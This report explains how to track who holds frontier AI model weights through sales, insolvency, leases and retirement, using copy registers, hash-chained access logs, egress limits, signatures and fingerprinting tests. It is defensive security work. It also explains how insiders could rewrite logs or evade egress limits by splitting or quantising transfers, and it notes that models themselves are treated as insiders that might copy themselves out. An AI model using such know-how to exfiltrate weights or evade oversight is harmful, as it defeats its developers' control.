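# Tracking who holds frontier AI model weights through sales, reorganisations, leases and retirement

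## Model weights, their holders and the ways they change hands

Custody tracking means recording who holds a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which its developer stores as files. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and a perfect copy costs almost nothing to make. Companies that own weights merge, sell parts of themselves, rent machines, run out of money and retire old products. Any of these events can leave behind an unlisted copy or pass the files to a holder who has no safety duty. No single statute or technical standard deals with the problem, so the tools for handling it come from computer security, corporate and insolvency law, and export control.

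### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers in the long chain of calculations that turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Training changes the weights over many examples until the outputs serve the developers' objective, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in a 2024 report on open models. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage.

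A study of how to secure weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, says that a holder of the files needs two more things to run the model. These are computing power for inference (running a trained model to get answers) and the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Neither is very hard to obtain. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers know and that an outsider might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, accordingly treats access to the weights as equivalent to having trained the model.

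Weights in a folder cannot do anything without the resources to run them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point when discussing AI agents that might copy themselves, and compares such files to DNA in a test tube. A model of several terabytes needs data-centre hardware, so the chips are worth tracking as well as the files. But companies rent out such hardware by the hour, so the need for it is more of a delay than a barrier to a determined holder.

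This report is mainly concerned with the weights of frontier models. New York and California both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's definition is in Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), and AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces California's in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both states count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on new data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine therefore exceeds the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, uses the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but Congress has not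 passed it.

RAND uses "frontier" differently, for models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones at the time of their development. The count of operations has an advantage for record-keeping, because it can be checked against a developer's training records without a debate about capability. But it misses some capable models. New York's legislators dropped distilled models, which are smaller models trained to mimic a larger one, from the final definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's definition may also change, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

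### Why a copied file differs from a sold machine

The buyer of a set of weights receives a copy, so the seller, unlike the seller of a machine, still has the original until somebody deletes it. Two terabytes can be copied over a connection of ten gigabits per second in about 27 minutes. *Proof of Retention*, an essay on preserving old models, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. The bill for a forgotten backup will therefore be too small for an accounts department to question.

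NTIA notes that a developer who publishes model weights cannot rescind access, because people who have downloaded the files can share them elsewhere even after a hosting site removes them. The French company Mistral AI chose to release its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could withdraw it. Weights that become public through accident or theft cannot be recalled either. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once the weights are public, so custody tracking is mainly useful for models whose weights have stayed private.

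A holder can also alter a copy by fine-tuning the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision, removing some of them or merging them with those of another model, all for far less than the cost of training from scratch. Two files may therefore be versions of one model even if they share no long run of identical data, and comparing the files alone will not reveal the connection.

RAND expects the size of frontier weights to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, since a transfer of terabytes is hard to hide in ordinary traffic. Commercial use reduces this advantage, because large authorised transfers become routine and an unauthorised one stands out less. *Certified Safe* describes the weights of a newly trained model as effectively a single file somewhere in the developer's lab, but this is true only until the model goes into service. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting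 weights during inference, describes how providers then run the model on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many places at once.

### Ownership, custody, keys and responsibility

In an invented example, Corrie Labs has trained one model, Heron, with 2 × 10^26 operations, and had revenue of $600 million last year. Heron's weights fill two terabytes. Corrie keeps a master copy on its own storage and a backup at a second site. It also rents forty servers from a cloud host, Stonebridge, and each server stores a full copy to answer customers' requests. This makes forty-two copies, all encrypted in storage with keys that Corrie controls.

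Corrie legally owns Heron, but ownership of weights is weaker than ownership of a building. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a client guide from the US law firm Baker Donelson, lawyers commonly treat weights as trade secrets, if any protection applies at all. Trade-secret protection depends on whether the company took reasonable measures to keep the secret, so a developer that loses track of its copies weakens its legal claim to them.

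Custody is the practical ability to read, copy, run or delete the weights, regardless of who legally owns them. Corrie has custody of all forty-two copies. Stonebridge has partial custody of forty of them, because its administrators control the servers and could wipe or duplicate the disks.

Whether Stonebridge could use a duplicate depends on the keys. An administrator who copies an encrypted disk without its key gets two terabytes of unreadable data. The protection is weaker while Heron is running, because a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. *CloakLM* addresses this exposure by scrambling the layout of the weights in the chips' memory. The keys can also change hands without any file moving. If a Corrie engineer gives them to Stonebridge, the host gains full custody of forty copies that were already in its building.

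New York and California both place legal responsibility on the "frontier developer", defined as a person who trained or began to train a frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Corrie meets both conditions. Stonebridge hosts Heron but has trained no models, so it is not a frontier developer. Buying the files would not make the buyer one either. However, New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership changes.

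### What each event changes

Corrie trained Heron, owns it, can open every copy and is legally responsible for it. The table starts with Corrie's forty-two copies and tracks them through seven events that can divide these roles among different parties.

| Event | Copies | Ownership | Custody | Keys | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale: a buyer purchases Corrie itself | Still 42 | Corrie | Corrie, under a new parent | Corrie | Corrie |
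| Asset sale: a buyer purchases Heron without the company | At least 43 until Corrie deletes its own | Buyer | Buyer, and Corrie until deletion | Buyer sets new keys; Corrie's still open the old copies | Corrie trained Heron; the buyer may have no duties |
| Reorganisation: Heron moves to a sister company | 42, or more if staff move the files to new systems | Sister company | Often the same engineers | Often the same engineers | The company that trained Heron, perhaps now an empty shell |
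| Licence, with delivery of the files | At least 43 | Corrie | Corrie and the licensee | Each for its own copies | Corrie |
| Hosting or lease | One more for each added server; leftovers possible on returned machines | Corrie | Corrie, partly shared with the host | Corrie or the host, by contract | Corrie |
| Insolvency | 42 at first | Corrie's estate, subject to creditors' claims | Whoever still has working access | Possibly lost with departing staff | Corrie, while it exists |
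| Retirement | A few in an archive, or none | Corrie | Whoever runs the archive | Destroying every key makes encrypted copies unreadable | Corrie |

As the table suggests, a share sale is usually harmless to the files, but it can change how the law treats the company. Because the $500 million test includes affiliates' revenue, a small frontier developer that joins a large group can come under the heavier duties even if no files move. Insolvency can have the opposite effect. If Corrie's revenue fell from $600 million to $400 million in the year before it failed, and it had no affiliates with revenue, it would no longer count as a large developer just when its files were least secure.

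The difficulty with an asset sale is that the seller, Corrie, may still have copies of the weights. The buyer can check that its own copy works, but it cannot inspect Corrie's storage. A promise to delete covers only the copies Corrie knows about, so any backup missing from Corrie's list stays with a company that no longer owns the model.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its staff without buying the company. RAND observes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to carry away in memory, so the buyer can get everything except the hardware. The original company keeps its copies of the weights but has fewer people to guard them.

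Licensees who worry that a supplier will fail may ask for escrow, in which a third party stores the weights and releases them on an agreed event such as insolvency. Baker Donelson reports that this protection is becoming more common as suppliers fail. Escrow creates one more copy of the weights, held by a party that neither owns nor runs the model.

When a developer becomes insolvent, it can be unclear who owns its model weights. If the developer built its model by fine-tuning another firm's under a non-transferable licence, a buyer may get far less than it paid for. Courts have decided little on this question. Baker Donelson describes the 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai's parent company as a case mostly about alleged fraud, which left open how model weights should be treated.

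### Three ways out of oversight

Weights can leave oversight when a copy is missing from the copy register, a list of every device and location where a model's weights are stored. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models includes such a register among its security measures. Suppose a Corrie engineer made a forty-third copy of Heron for a weekend test and never listed it. Corrie later sells the model, deletes the forty-two listed copies and certifies, in good faith but wrongly, that it has none left. *Proof of Retention* notes that a lab could delete a retired model without anyone knowing. It is just as hard for outsiders to notice that a lab has kept an undisclosed copy.

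Complete records do not help if a known holder has no duties. Even if everyone knows that a property company bought Heron in an asset sale and keeps it on a server in Ohio, the New York and Californian definitions of a frontier developer do not cover the company if it has never trained a frontier model. New York's definition of a "person" also covers only nongovernmental bodies, which excludes a public agency that holds weights. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are the extreme case. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and several co-authors warn that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Only a contract or a change in the law can impose duties on a holder that has none.

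A register of copies can also be lost when the company that kept it fails or the staff who maintained it leave. Baker Donelson notes that companies in distress have often cut security spending and personnel, so the people who know where the backups are may leave before a trustee can ask them. If Corrie failed in this way, an investigator could still trace the forty rented servers through Stonebridge's invoices, but those invoices would not show the backup at the second site.

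## Keeping a register of copies and a log of access

A copy register lists where a model's weights are at a given moment. An access log records who read, copied, moved or deleted the files, and when. A company needs both to account for its copies. It needs the log to explain how the weights reached a particular machine, and the register for a starting count to which it can apply the log's thousands of events.

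### What the EU Code requires of its signatories

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures are for models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, pairs each security objective with a measure for reaching it. For copies of model weights, which it calls parameters, the objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", and the measure is a secure internal registry of those devices and locations.

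The registry is the first in a list of protections for stored weights in Appendix 4.2. Signatories control access to every device that stores weights, and an alert goes off if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage. They encrypt the files in transit and in storage with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to protect them. They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents. Where appropriate, they also use hardware that can prove which software it is running. Only necessary staff may enter the data centres, and inspectors regularly look for unauthorised people and devices.

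Appendix 4.3 covers the software and people with access to weights in use. Signatories explicitly authorise each program and person, require multi-factor authentication and review these permissions at least every six months. They also check the software for weaknesses, limit how fast it can send out data, and keep down the number of people who can bypass these restrictions. Appendix 4.4 adds background checks for anyone who might read or alter the weights, training in spotting insider threats, and sandboxes, closed environments that stop a model from copying itself out. The Code treats AI models as possible insiders and accidental leaks as insider threats.

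The alerts and six-monthly checks help keep a registry accurate. An alert can reveal a new copy, and a check can reveal an engineer who has changed jobs but can still copy the weights. However, if an engineer moves to another team the day after a check, the old permission can last for half a year, and the company could change owners in that time. None of the three appendices requires a log of each time someone reads or copies the weights, although the alerts would be hard to run without one.

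Signatories may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same accountability if they justify the change to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. They describe their security measures to the AI Office in a report on each model, but the registry itself is an internal document.

Which copies count depends partly on what "unreleased" means. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 protect "unreleased" parameters, but the Code does not define the word. Corrie Labs, the invented developer from the previous section, might argue that it released Heron when it began selling access to it. But the security commitment as a whole applies until the weights are available for public download or securely deleted, which makes more sense if "unreleased" means "not public". The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, so a private model can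 drop out of the security rules as open-weight models improve.

The Code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, and that they must still comply with the AI Act. The signatories named on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers weights. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign and that signatories can expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. Those benefits give developers a real incentive to keep a registry, but following the Code is not, according to its text, conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

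### Inventories and audit trails in the UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, though it uses "shall" for the provisions that anyone following it must meet. Under provision 5.1, developers, system operators and data custodians (those who control the data a system uses) keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on one another. They also need tools to track and authenticate these assets and manage their versions. Provision 2.3 requires developers to create an audit trail of the operation and lifecycle management of their models. They should also log changes to a model's configuration.

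The UK government intended its code to become the basis of an international standard. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, repeats these provisions almost word for word. ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It also requires system operators to log system and user actions to support investigations, which is closer to an access log than anything in the EU Code's three appendices.

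Both texts cover more kinds of organisation than the EU Code does. A system operator is any business responsible for deploying a model within its own infrastructure, or one that does this for others under contract. Stonebridge, the cloud host in the Corrie example, would probably qualify if it ran Heron as a service for Corrie, but this is less clear if it only rented out the machines. The UK government says that a firm that sells models without developing or deploying them is unlikely to be in scope, so a broker that bought Heron to sell it on could hold the weights with no inventory duty under the UK code.

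The provision covers more but is less precise. An inventory of "assets" could list Heron once without mentioning the forty servers that store it. The EU Code expressly applies to each copy, and a company that wants to track custody would have to read this provision the same way.

### What developers have published about their own controls

In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND urged developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems. Both regulators and companies now use this advice as a reference. Samwald and colleagues name the study as guidance against which signatories can describe their security. Anthropic lists it among the guidance for its ASL-3 security standard, which is designed to stop most attackers from stealing weights. RAND also has an online tool that recommends specific controls, such as encrypting weights, storing them in isolation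 and restricting physical access to the sites where they are kept.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025 and described some of them in a report. Employees who need access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic collects security events in a central log and uses software that alerts it to unusual activity. Partners that run its models on their own systems must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval of access. An older Anthropic standard called for strict rules on copies of weights within the company's networks and for storage only on approved systems.

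These measures would provide much of the information a copy register needs, but the security section of the report does not describe such a register or give a number of copies. The only insiders the standard covers are "basic" ones, whom Anthropic defines as those without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have that access or can request it for a limited time, and they are the people best placed to make an unlisted copy. Anthropic says it is working on stronger protections, and the two-party rule does make it harder for such an insider to make a secret copy alone.

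Outsiders can do little to check how well the controls work. Anthropic said in 2026 that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since introducing them. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly so that attackers do not learn about current protections. Full-time employees, the board and a trust with a role in the company's governance can read the whole document. Withholding details is sensible, since a published list of every server holding weights would help thieves, but it means that a buyer, creditor or regulator would have to ask for the records directly.

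Log quality matters most after an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, and in which nobody took weights. A developer can confidently say that nobody took its weights only if its logs cover every route by which the files could have left.

### What to record

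The EU Code specifies only that a registry should cover devices and locations. An entry with just a server's name and address would be of limited use in a sale or an insolvency, when someone who has never worked at the company may have to find the copy, open it and work out who is responsible for it. The table below shows a fuller entry for one of Corrie's copies.

| Register field | Example | Use |
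|---|---|---|
| Copy number | H-017 | Connects the copy to entries in the log |
| Model and version | Heron 1.2 | Separates the original from fine-tuned versions |
| File hash | A short code calculated from the files | Shows whether the files have changed |
| Device | Serial numbers of the server and disk | Identifies the hardware even if it moves |
| Location | Stonebridge, hall 3, rack 12 | Tells an inspector where to look |
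| Owner and custodian | Corrie; Stonebridge's operations team | Separates legal ownership from practical control |
| Encryption key | Key K-09, which Corrie controls | Shows who can open the files |
| Origin | Copied from H-001, log entry 4,118 | Allows an auditor to trace the copy back to the master |
| Purpose and review date | Serving customers; 3 September | Prompts staff to delete copies they no longer need |
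| Last check | 1 June; files present | Shows how recent the information is |
| End of life | Blank until deletion, then date, method and witness | Supports a later claim that the copy is gone |

Corrie also has to decide what counts as one copy. In the example each server stores all of Heron, but a company can split a larger model across several machines, none of which holds enough of it to run it. The register then needs a line for each part and a shared number for the whole model. Automatic backups are easier to overlook, because a storage system may duplicate a disk every night without an engineer starting the copy. Weights that a server has loaded into working memory disappear when the power goes off, so they belong in the log rather than the register of stored copies.

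The log has a new entry for every event. Several of the fields are based on Anthropic's two-party rule, which produces a reason, a second approver and an expiry time for each grant of access. The example entry below records the creation of copy H-017.

| Log field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,118 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Person or program | Engineer's name and security key |
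| Action | Copy |
| Source and destination | H-001 to Stonebridge server 17 |
| Data moved | 2 TB |
| Reason | Extra capacity for customers |
| Approver and expiry | Second engineer; permission ends at 16:02 |
| Outcome | Complete; new register line H-017 |
| Hash of the previous entry | Copied from entry 4,117 |

Most entries in the access log will come from programs, since a server reads the weights from disk whenever it restarts. Logging only people's actions would leave out the accounts that handle the files most often, and a thief could use one of those accounts.

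### How chained hashes reveal changes to a log

An administrator who has made an improper copy has an obvious reason to edit the log afterwards. The last field in the table makes this difficult. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on the entire history up to that point. If H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash of entry n, then

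h(n) = H(contents of entry n, h(n − 1)).

Suppose entry 4,200 records an engineer copying Heron to a workstation, and someone later changes the destination to an approved server. The edit changes the entry's hash, which no longer matches the value stored in entry 4,201. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break there.

The chain alone will not stop an administrator who controls the whole log from rewriting it and recalculating every hash from entry 4,201 onwards. To make such changes detectable, Corrie can regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the company, such as an auditor. If the auditor has the original hash of entry 4,500, the rewritten log will show a different hash for that entry and the auditor will notice. The hash is only a few dozen characters long and discloses nothing about the weights, so Corrie has little reason not to send it every hour.

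Frequent deposits matter because entries made since the last one can still be changed. If Corrie sent a hash only once a month, an administrator could rewrite up to a month of history undetected. The chain also protects only what the system recorded. If the engineer attached a disk to a machine without logging, the chain would be intact but contain no trace of the copy.

### Balancing the number of copies

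A register and a log can be checked against each other with simple bookkeeping. For any period,

closing copies = opening copies + copies made + copies received − copies destroyed.

Corrie might calculate this balance every month for the servers it rents from Stonebridge. Corrie starts the month with 40 copies. Staff make 12 more for new servers, receive none from outside and destroy 9 on machines that Corrie is returning. The register should therefore show 40 + 12 + 0 − 9 = 43 copies. Corrie then scans the servers and finds 43.

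If the scan had found 44, somebody might have made a copy without recording it, or a deletion might have failed. A result of 42 could mean an unrecorded deletion or a server that was offline during the scan. Even a matching total can hide mistakes, because one unrecorded copy and one unrecorded deletion cancel out. Corrie should therefore check each line of the register against the serial numbers from the scan, as well as comparing the totals.

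Nuclear facilities keep a similar account of uranium and plutonium, which international inspectors use to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The figure they look at is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 528 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Whatever the cause, the operator knows there is something to explain, because uranium that has gone elsewhere is no longer in the store.

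Unlike uranium, model weights usually stay with the sender when they are sent to someone else. When the plant ships 90 kg of uranium, its stock falls by 90 kg, the recipient's rises by the same amount and the total does not change. When Corrie sends Heron to a licensee, the total rises by one copy, so the copy balance has no term for shipments. If a copy leaves on a physical disk, Corrie would subtract it along with the destroyed ones. Counting copies is more exact than weighing uranium, but it does not reveal theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves no shortfall.

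Corrie's register lists 43 copies and the scan found 43 on the servers, which shows that the records for those servers are consistent. The scan would still find 43 if an engineer also had a copy of Heron on a workstation it did not cover. Corrie can reduce this risk by listing its machines from sources other than the register, such as purchase records, cloud bills and the host's invoices, and scanning every machine listed. Those sources would not include a personal laptop or a disk in a drawer.

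The nuclear practice of comparing the sender's books with the recipient's still works for transfers that both parties record. Each copy that a licensee lists as received should match an entry in Corrie's log, and an unmatched entry in either record is a reason to investigate.

### Why limits on outgoing traffic matter

A copy outside the scanned machines must have left the monitored ones, and the files are large enough that sending them over a slow network connection takes a long time. A model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 TB. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the connection speed.

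| Speed of connection | One trillion weights (1 TB) | Heron (2 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 185 days |

At the top speed, the files would be gone before anyone could read an alert, while at the lowest a security team would have three months to notice the transfer of the smaller model. A limit that low need not interfere with a text service, because 1 Mbit/s is enough for around 20,000 words of plain text a second, though images and video would need far more.

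Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights, and these controls can block suspicious traffic. It expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's other infrastructure. Anthropic also had to learn how data was leaving its internal systems. That knowledge may be as valuable for custody tracking as the limits themselves, because a company that knows every route out can better support a claim that its register is complete.

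A limit has to apply to the total flow, because a hundred connections capped at 1 Mbit/s each add up to 100 Mbit/s, which brings the time for one terabyte back down to 22 hours. A thief could also store the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 before sending them, which would halve the transfer time but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

Legitimate transfers are a harder problem. Corrie's 12 new copies came to 24 TB, which would take about six years to send at 1 Mbit/s but a little over five hours at 10 Gbit/s. Corrie needs a fast route for such deliveries, and anyone who gains control of that route can avoid the limit. Corrie could open the route only after two people approve, for a fixed time and to a named destination. It could also record the volume sent so that an auditor can compare it with the new lines in the register. Anthropic lists reducing the exceptions to its controls as remaining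 work.

Heron's two terabytes would also fit on a portable drive, and a limit on network traffic would not stop someone carrying the drive out of the building. To prevent that, Corrie has to rely on the physical measures in the EU Code, such as restricted entry to data centres, inspections for unauthorised devices and rules on removable media.

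## Proving that a file is the model on record

Suppose an auditor finds an unlabelled drive holding two terabytes of files in a former Corrie engineer's desk. The auditor can use the register and the log to explain the drive only if someone can show which model it contains. If nobody has changed the files, a short calculation identifies the model. Altered files require statistical tests, which vary widely in their error rates and in the access they need.

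### How a hash and a signature identify a file

Corrie's register already has a hash for each copy. Corrie creates it by running each of Heron's files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes, and saving the codes in a list. The auditor runs the files on the drive through the same function and compares the results with the list. A computer that processes a gigabyte a second hashes Heron in about 33 minutes. If every code matches, the files are the same, because the odds of a different file producing a given code by chance are about one in 10^77.

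Someone who swaps the files could swap the list too, so the comparison is only as trustworthy as the list. A digital signature makes such a swap detectable. Corrie keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the list of hashes. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from Corrie's private key and that nobody has altered the list since.

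*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for doing this with AI models. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A large model consists of many files, including settings and the software that splits text into pieces. In OMS, a single signature covers a list of the hashes of all these files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so Corrie could add it without repackaging two terabytes of weights.

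A dishonest employee with access to the private key could sign some other model as Corrie's. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a way to reduce this risk. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the person or program signing the model and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The company can check a log of signatures for any it did not authorise. The certificate and log entry remain usable as evidence after the certificate expires, which would help a buyer whose seller no longer exists. A company that does not want a public log can run its own.

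NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every model version in its online catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle site on a prototype that signs models as their authors upload them. A signature made at upload shows that the files have not changed since then, but not that they are the ones that came out of training. Signing the files at the end of training would show this too.

Under provision 8.1.2 of the UK government's voluntary code, developers are to release hashes for any model components they share, so that recipients can check the components are authentic. A licensee that received Heron could use this provision to ask for the hashes. The provision does not mention signatures, so the licensee would need to get the hashes by a route it trusts. It also does not apply to weights that a developer never shares. If Heron leaked, outsiders would have no published hash to compare with the leaked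 files, although Corrie could make the comparison itself.

A hash or signature also applies only to stored files. Sharif's individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force notes that signing model files does not cover the answers a model produces. A customer who uses Heron over the internet therefore cannot tell from a signature whether the replies come from the signed weights. A hash does not prove that its holder still has the file either, because the holder can keep the hash and delete the weights.

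### Why small changes defeat a hash

Companies routinely change weights without intending to hide them. Suppose one of Heron's weights is 0.7312. To save memory, an engineer might compress the model by rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.125, which turns this one into 0.75. Fine-tuning might move it to 0.7298. Merging Heron equally with a model whose corresponding weight is 0.4210 would give 0.5761. The altered model may answer most questions much as before, but its hash will be completely different.

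Even saving the same numbers in another format changes the hash, because the new file arranges them differently. Corrie can avoid this problem by loading both files and hashing the numbers in a fixed order. This works only if every number is identical, so it does not help with a compressed or fine-tuned version.

Good records are enough to trace changes that Corrie makes itself. When an engineer compresses Heron, the log can record the hash of the original, the settings used and the hash of the result. An auditor can then repeat the conversion or follow the entries back to the master copy. It is harder to identify a file that somebody changed without making a record, or one that belongs to a company that doesn't want to explain it.

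### Copies, derivatives and imitations

A copy contains the same numbers as the original. To make a derivative, someone changes those numbers, for example by fine-tuning. An imitation, or distilled model, is trained on another model's answers. A rival could send Heron a million questions, collect the replies and train its own model on them. The rival's model might sound very like Heron, but Heron's weights would never have left Corrie's servers.

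Only a copy or a derivative is evidence that custody failed. An imitation may break Corrie's terms of service, but investigating it will not lead Corrie to a missing copy. A product can also be a derivative of one model and an imitation of another, for example if the rival fine-tunes an open-weight model on Heron's answers.

Papers on identifying models differ on whether a distilled model counts as related to its source. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if they began training from different random numbers, even if one learned from the other's outputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes distilled models among the relatives of each model family. An expert who reports that two products are "related" should therefore say which definition the test used. The law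 may use a different definition, since legislators set their own thresholds for when a modified model counts as a new one.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model that survives changes to its files and shows which model it came from. The most reliable fingerprints come from the weights. Zhu and colleagues' test relies on the random numbers that training starts from. A model trained from scratch gets its own, while a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's.

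Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating units, and each unit has its own set of weights. In two independent models, there is no reason for the first unit of one to resemble the first unit of the other. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how closely the order of the partners agrees with the original order:

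r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. Suppose a layer has four units. If their partners come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every d is 0 and r is 1. If the order is 3, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0, which means no agreement.

A perfect match would occur by luck once in 24 attempts with four units, and once in about 3.6 million with ten. The test turns the agreement in each layer into a p-value, the probability of seeing a match at least this close if the models were independent, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

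Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 open-weight models with the same design as Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. In the published examples, the p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to store, while those for independent pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test still worked on Llemma, whose developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

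Similar training did not produce a false match. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The two main versions of the test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, which is no evidence of a link. Comparing the models' outputs is less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to CodeLlama, which was derived from it.

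The test has also identified the origin of a leaked file. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, which leaked from Mistral AI, with Llama 2-70B and again got a p-value too small to store. Two other models of the same design gave values above 0.5. Such a result can show where a leaked model came from, but not who leaked it.

These p-values are exact only if the developer of one of the models trained it in the ordinary way. A determined holder can also disguise a model to weaken some fingerprints, and this version of the test may then miss the connection. Zhu and colleagues offer a more robust test that can compare models of different designs and withstood the disguises they tried. It gave values near zero for every related pair, and its results on the 141 independent pairs looked like ordinary p-values. But its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, and an opposing expert in a lawsuit could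 challenge it on that basis.

Other research suggests that weights are usually a better guide than a model's internal activity. Tang and colleagues compared six methods on 56 models from seven families, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Two methods based on weights found 92% and 94% of the related pairs without a false alarm, although one was tested on fewer pairs because it could not handle compressed models. Three methods based on the values inside a model as it processes text found every related pair but also wrongly flagged between 71% and 100% of the unrelated ones.

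One likely reason for the false alarms is that separate models learn similar patterns from similar data. Tang and colleagues measured this similarity across seven unrelated models and got an average of 0.69 after training, compared with 0.46 when they replaced the weights with random numbers. Their own method instead measures how much each layer changes the internal values on 200 test inputs, and it classified every pair correctly. The result is promising, but others need to confirm it because it comes from the method's inventors and covers seven families of fairly small models. The examiner still needs to see inside the suspect model while it runs, even though the method does not compare weights directly.

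Heavily modified models remain difficult to identify. *AWM*, a paper on another weight-based method, lists long further training, reinforcement learning and the removal of parts of a model among the main obstacles. *SELF* (2025), which tested 65 models, reports that every method in its comparison missed a merged model containing only a little of the original. Performance on larger models is also uncertain. The largest models in Zhu and colleagues' tests had 70 billion weights, whereas Heron would have two trillion if each took up 8 bits.

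### Tests that need only a model's answers

A company that suspects a competitor will rarely have the competitor's weights, but it can usually buy access to the product and ask it questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use the answers as evidence. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which a later text covers an earlier one, because language models retain more from recent training examples than from old ones.

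To apply the test, Corrie would need a record of the order in which Heron was trained on its documents. It would take a random sample of them and estimate the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text. If the suspect derives from Heron, it should on average assign slightly higher probabilities to the later documents. An independent model should show no such pattern, because Corrie shuffled the documents at random. The shuffling also lets Corrie calculate exactly how often an independent model would produce a pattern this strong by chance.

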